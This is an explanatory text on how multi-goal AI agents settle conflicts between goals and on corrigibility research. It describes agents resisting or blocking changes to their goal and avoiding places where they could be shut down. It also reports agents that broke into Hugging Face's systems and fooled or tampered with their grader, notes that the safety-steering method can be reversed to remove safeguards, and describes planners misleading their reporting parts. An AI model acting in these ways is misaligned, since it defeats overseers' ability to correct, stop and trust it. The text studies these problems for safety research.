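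A new kind of goal, such as recharging the robot's battery, needs a new module. How much else needs training depends on the selection mechanism:

| Selection mechanism | What the designer has to train besides the new module |
|---|---|
| Sum of values, modules use Sarsa | The other modules, because the agent will now move differently |
| Sum of values, modules use Q-learning | Nothing, but the illusion of control remains |
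| Lexicographic order | Every module below the new one |
| Auction | Probably the other modules, because their bids depend on their rivals |
| Learned arbiter | The arbiter, which has no values for the new module |

#### Steering a finished agent

A designer can also adjust a trained agent's choices as it plays, without retraining it. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games. Each scene offers a choice of actions, labelled with the points they earn and with harms such as killing, stealing and deception.

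The researchers trained an agent on each of ten games to score points. Using other games from the benchmark, they trained a separate classifier for each type of harm, which reads a scene and an action and estimates whether the harm is present. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average. During play, the program chooses an action as follows:

1. It converts the game agent's Q-values into probabilities, P_RL, with higher values getting higher probabilities.
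2. It converts the classifier's scores into a second set of probabilities, P_attribute, with harmful actions getting lower probabilities.
3. It mixes the two: π(a) = (1 − α)P_RL(a) + αP_attribute(a).

Suppose the game agent gives attacking a probability of 0.8 and retreating 0.2, while the classifier's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 0.5, the probability of attacking falls to 0.45. The harmful action becomes less likely but is still possible.

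In the results below, points are a percentage of those available, and the other two columns are relative to an agent that moves at random, which scores 100:

| Agent | Points | All ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | **29.67** | 162.05 | 163.67 |
| Same agent, shaped with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Same agent, shaped with α = 1 | 11.9 | **94.7** | **87.9** |
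| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |

Shaping with α = 0.5 reduced violations to the level of random play, but it lowered the agent's score by 47%. With α = 1, where the classifier alone chooses the actions, the agent scored no better than random play.

The last agent, an earlier design, was trained with a penalty subtracted from the Q-values of harmful actions. It lost only 7% of its points and reduced violations by about nine tenths as much as shaping did with α = 0.5. On these totals, the earlier design balanced points against violations better, although Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms it in ethical behaviour.

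The case for the shaped agents is stronger for individual harms, because each agent targeted only one. With α = 1, killing fell to 50.41, compared with 102.31 for the agent with the conscience, and deception fell to 64.56, compared with 98.38. But agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying was often the alternative to violence in the games.

Some of the lost points may come from scenes where no action is harmful. If a classifier gives four harmless actions equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25. With α = 0.5, a move's probability then drops from the game agent's 0.9 to 0.575. An arbiter that applied the classifier only when some action looked harmful might avoid this drop.

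The same method can undo a restriction. Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers' preferences and applied them to the agents with the artificial conscience. Violations rose, and rates of deception, killing and intended harm came close to those of the agent trained only for points. If an overseer can easily add a safety goal this way, anyone else with access to the program can remove or reverse it.

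### Protecting a safety goal

A safety goal may also lose influence while the agent runs, because another goal outweighs it. Suppose an agent can proceed or stop. Proceeding is worth 5 more than stopping for the task but 3 less for safety. The table shows what the agent does under four rules, and what happens if the task's gain rises to 50:

| Rule | Task gains 5, safety loses 3 | Task gains 50, safety loses 3 |
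|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | Proceeds (5 − 3 = 2) | Proceeds (50 − 3 = 47) |
| Sum with double weight on safety | **Stops** (5 − 6 = −1) | Proceeds (50 − 6 = 44) |
| Winner-Pays auction with a high enough maximum bid | Proceeds, because a gain of 5 beats 3 | Proceeds |
| Strict priority for safety | **Stops** | **Stops** |

With a weight of w on safety, the agent proceeds whenever the task gain exceeds 3w, so a large enough gain can override any fixed weight. The same is true of an auction, since a module with more to gain can bid more. Under strict priority, no task gain can override safety, as long as the designer sets the tolerance on the safety goal below 3.

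Weights can enforce a strict priority among goals if the task's reward has an upper limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this to design an assistant that is corrigible, meaning it stays open to correction and shutdown. The assistant can wait for a person's decision, act at once and disable its off switch, or shut itself down. It has five scores, for deferring to the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task.

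Waiting scores +1 for deference, and either alternative scores −1, a difference of 2. To make waiting the best choice, the weight on deference has to outweigh everything the assistant could gain elsewhere by not waiting. Truthfulness can differ by 2, side effects by 1, and a task score between −B and B by 2B. The condition is therefore:

2w(deference) > 2w(truth) + w(side effects) + 2B × w(task)

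With B = 5 and weights of 22 for truth, 21 for side effects and 1 for the task, the right side is 44 + 21 + 10 = 75. A weight of 38 on deference makes the left side 76, which is just enough.

Nayebi proves that, with this and two similar conditions, the best policy in a single round is to wait, leave the switch working and tell the truth. If the assistant learns its scores imperfectly, its probability of failure is at most

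ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where each Δ is the margin by which one condition holds, and ε is the error in planning plus four times the largest error in the learned total. If every margin is 10 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 3%. A margin of 1, as in 76 against 75, would by itself allow a 10% chance of failure.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all five standard conditions for corrigibility, but the proof applies only to games in which the agent can shut itself down or overwrite its own reward, and the reward wrongly counts some catastrophic states as good. Nayebi's five scores also become a single number once the agent weights and adds them, so the protection must come from what the scores measure and how much the weights differ.

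*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a different argument for ranked goals. A utility that adds shutdown and usefulness together can be impossible to learn fully from examples of people's preferences. Which of the two requirements it meets can depend on how often the examples favour shutting down over continuing. A two-layer lexicographic utility can represent both.

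The main weakness of all these schemes is that they give the safety goal priority without ensuring that it is accurate. If the safety module fails to detect a new hazard, it may rate proceeding and stopping equally, and under strict priority the agent then chooses based on the task. Nayebi's limit on failures depends on a maximum error across every possible situation, so one unfamiliar situation could invalidate it. If the safety module instead wrongly assigns a loss of 3 to a harmless action, the agent will refuse that action whether the task would gain 5 or 5,000.

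### Changing the governing goal

An overseer may want to replace an agent's current goal while the agent is running. If the agent can predict this change, interfering with it may help the agent achieve its current goal.

Suppose that, under an agent's current goal, continuing with that goal is worth 10 and being switched to another is worth 2. If the agent expects a switch and can block it, but blocking subtracts 1, then blocking is worth 9 and accepting the switch is worth 2, so an agent that maximises its current goal will block. It would do so whenever blocking subtracted less than 8. If being switched were instead worth 12 under the current goal, the agent would do better to cause the switch itself.

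The auctions depend on a similar incentive. A module that expects 10 with control and 2 without it has a control gain of 8, which it can use to outbid its rivals. This is safe as long as bidding is the module's only way to keep control.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) demonstrates an agent's incentive to preserve its reward function in a simulated world where the agent builds cars. Some actions changed the agent's reward function without reducing the number of cars it made. The agent was sometimes indifferent to such a change, but it never chose one that would have led to materially different behaviour later. It also had an incentive to stop anything else in the world from corrupting its reward function.

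This agent planned ahead with full knowledge of its world. A learning agent may never form an accurate prediction of being switched. Suppose a module can take a one-step route through a room or a three-step detour. Either route leads to a state worth 10 if the module keeps control, but another module always takes over in the room, which reduces the room's value to 2. With γ = 0.9, the module would value the two routes like this:

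| How the module learns | Through the room | Detour | Route it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, as if it will keep control | 0.9 × 10 = **9** | 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 | Room |
| Sarsa, from what actually happens | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9³ × 10 = **7.29** | Detour |

Earlier sections treated the illusion of control as a defect, but here it keeps the module from avoiding the room where the other module takes over. Learning accurate values can lead the module to avoid that room. This is harmless if the other module only avoids wolves. But if the other module shuts the agent down, the same learning would steer the agent away from places where people can shut it down.

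#### Utility indifference

One proposed remedy is utility indifference, which gives the agent a compensating reward when a switch happens. In the example, continuing is worth 10 and being switched is worth 2, so a compensation of 8 makes them equal. Blocking the switch subtracts 1, which leaves the agent with 9, and causing the switch gains it nothing.

The compensation has to be accurate. If it is 6.5 instead of 8, accepting the switch is worth 8.5, and blocking it is still better, even after subtracting 1 for the blocking. If it is 9.5, being switched is worth 11.5, and the agent should try to cause the switch.

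*Human Control* (2023) describes other problems that remain even when compensation is exact. Compensation removes the agent's incentive to control the instruction, but it does not make the agent prepare to follow one. Suppose keeping the receiver for the switch signal charged reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. The agent expects 10 whether or not a signal arrives, so it does better by letting the receiver run down.

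An improved version, causal indifference, has the agent plan as if something outside its influence, such as a coin toss, decided whether it will be instructed to switch. With a coin toss, if a charged receiver improves the outcome by 3 when the agent has to switch, charging it is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1, so the agent keeps it charged. According to *Human Control*, this version also discourages the agent from building other agents that resist correction. But it gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed, and a person who doesn't know what the agent is doing may never send the signal.

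### When agents are copied and selected

How an agent settles conflicts between goals can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because developers keep and copy the agents that do well. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled this process in *Alignment by Socialization* for agents that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct.

In each generation, all the copies of an agent face the same situation, and the environment rewards one of the two actions. Copies that took the rewarded action reproduce, and the rest disappear. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, and each successful copy produces two new ones:

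| Share of copies that do the task | Chance that a given copy is successful | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | **80%** | Extinct the first time the environment rewards conduct |
| 90% | 74% | 16% |
| 80% | 68% | **21%** |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but a population of copies grows fastest when its choices match the environment's rewards. This holds only if all the copies face the same judgement. If each copy were judged separately, the successes and failures would average out, and the population would grow fastest by always doing the task.

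Brennan and colleagues compared three ways of settling the conflict. Agents that always do the task thrive in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion. But in a simulated human environment that sometimes rewarded conduct, populations of these agents lasted an average of 1.6 generations.

The second agent uses fixed weights. Its probability of doing the task depends on the task's stakes, u_T, and the importance of the rule, u_C:

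probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_T·u_T − θ_C·u_C))

The best weights for their environment were θ_T = 2.18 and θ_C = 2.98. Humans in the model never reward breaking a rule of importance 2.5, but with these weights the formula gives a 0.5% chance of breaking it when the task's stakes are 1, 29% when they are 3, and 99.6% when they are 6. A fixed weight again lets high enough stakes override the rule, though here the chance rises gradually instead of jumping at a threshold.

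The third agent learns from experience. For each situation, it counts how often humans rewarded the task, and it does the task about that often. After meeting a situation 139 times without a reward for the task, it does the task there about 0.7% of the time. Higher stakes don't change that rate, but a change in the environment can. After 100 experiences that rewarded conduct, the agent needs another 100 in a sandbox that rewards the task before it does the task at least half the time. Its first violation is more likely than not to occur within the first 12 sandbox experiences.

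A prohibition prevents even that first violation, but it leaves no way to correct a mistake in the rule. If humans reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a population that never takes it disappears after 20 encounters on average. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions where the designer can be sure of the rule, and learning where human judgements are uncertain or may change.

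They also trained small neural networks to predict which action humans would reward, then moved them to a sandbox. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rules 12% of the time after about 21 sandbox experiences per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest experience broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5 experiences per situation. The experience an agent keeps training on may therefore matter as much as what it first learned.

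The results depend on the strong assumptions that unsuccessful copies leave nothing behind and that the agent can't ask a person for advice. Selection also favours whatever the environment rewards, which may differ from what people ought to value. Brennan and colleagues have not yet shown that real language models behave this way.

### Models without a labelled selector

Large language models can act as agents, but they have no labelled component that selects a goal. Brennan and colleagues describe an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave some 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the program that graded them. Because the agents had no goal selector to inspect,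 investigators had to infer this from their behaviour.

Written priorities, such as a developer's published ranking of instructions, don't fill this gap. Brennan and colleagues point out that a rule amounts to a prohibition only if the model's probability of breaking it is zero. Training on a single reward doesn't imply fixed weights between goals either, because the trade-offs in a learned reward can vary with the situation.

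*What goals will AIs have?* sets out six hypotheses about an imagined model that can do the work of AI research engineers. Three people estimated how likely each hypothesis was to feature prominently in the true account of the model's goals. More than one can be true, so the estimates don't have to add up to 100%:

| Hypothesis | What the model would do | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Follow the written rules, even when breaking them would earn more reward | 5–40% |
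| Developers' intentions | Do what the developers meant, even where the written rules differ | 15–40% |
| Unintended version of either | Keep some of the rules, or follow a convenient reading of them | 40–70% |
| Reward | Do whatever would score highest in training | 5–50% |
| Proxies | Pursue things that accompanied reward in training, such as resources or a rising score | 50–80% |
| Something else | For example, behave like an AI from science fiction | 50–90% |

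The main argument for the reward hypothesis is that a model with any other goal will sometimes earn less reward than it could, and training will then push it towards pursuing reward. But training is finite, the model's goal may rarely conflict with reward during it, and a simpler goal may earn the same reward. People's brains also learn from reward signals, yet most people don't devote their lives to pursuing them.

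A model that understands its developers' intentions won't necessarily adopt them. Their intentions affect training only through written rules and imperfect scoring. A scoring program can usually detect whether a task is finished but not always whether the model was honest, so training may favour a loose reading of the rule "always be honest". These estimates are informed guesses about a hypothetical system, and the people who made them disagreed widely.

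They agreed more about an if-else compromise, in which a model pursues one goal in some circumstances and another goal elsewhere. All three gave it at least 80%. Their estimates for a weighted compromise, which balances goals against each other, ranged from 40% to 90%. An if-else compromise resembles an arbiter, except that nobody has written down the condition for switching. The maze agent that went to the top right corner before looking for cheese followed a simple version of this pattern.

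An overseer could look for these patterns in a model's behaviour with a test that Brennan and colleagues propose for language models. The overseer keeps the rule and the model's training the same and raises the value of the task. If the model balances its goals with fixed weights, it should break the rule more often as the stakes rise. If it switches goals according to some other condition, the stakes alone should make little difference, and the overseer would have to vary the circumstances to find the condition. However, a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it.

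#### Separate rewards for separate parts

Developers could instead build more of the separation into the model. One reason to do so is that different parts of an agent sometimes need different rewards, even when they serve the same purpose.

A young songbird has to learn to sing and also decide when to practise. Let q be the quality of its song, from 0 to 1, and suppose that looking for food is worth 0.5. If q is the only reward for singing, a poor singer with q = 0.2 will look for food and never improve, while an excellent singer with q = 0.9 will practise all day. Separate rewards solve this problem: the part of the bird that controls the song gets q, and the part that decides whether to practise gets 1 − q. Practising is then worth 0.8 to the poor singer and 0.1 to the excellent one, so the poor singer practises and the excellent one looks for food.

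If the main reward trains every part of an agent to make bad outcomes seem less likely, the part of perception that recognises hazards may learn to overlook them. It is safer to train that part on the accuracy of its predictions instead of the main reward.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that designs solar panels and reports to its developers. If the developers train the whole system only on the quality of the finished design, they may reward misleading reports that keep the project going. They could instead train the part that plans the work on the quality of the design, and the part that writes the reports only on whether they are clear and honest.

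Separate rewards don't guarantee that the planner and the reporting part will stay independent. A capable planner might learn to mislead the reporting part or interfere with it in some other way. Developers would therefore need a working separation, and a way to check it, before the planner becomes capable enough to defeat it. They would also need to test whether the reporting part had learned to be honest or only to sound honest to whoever scored its reports.
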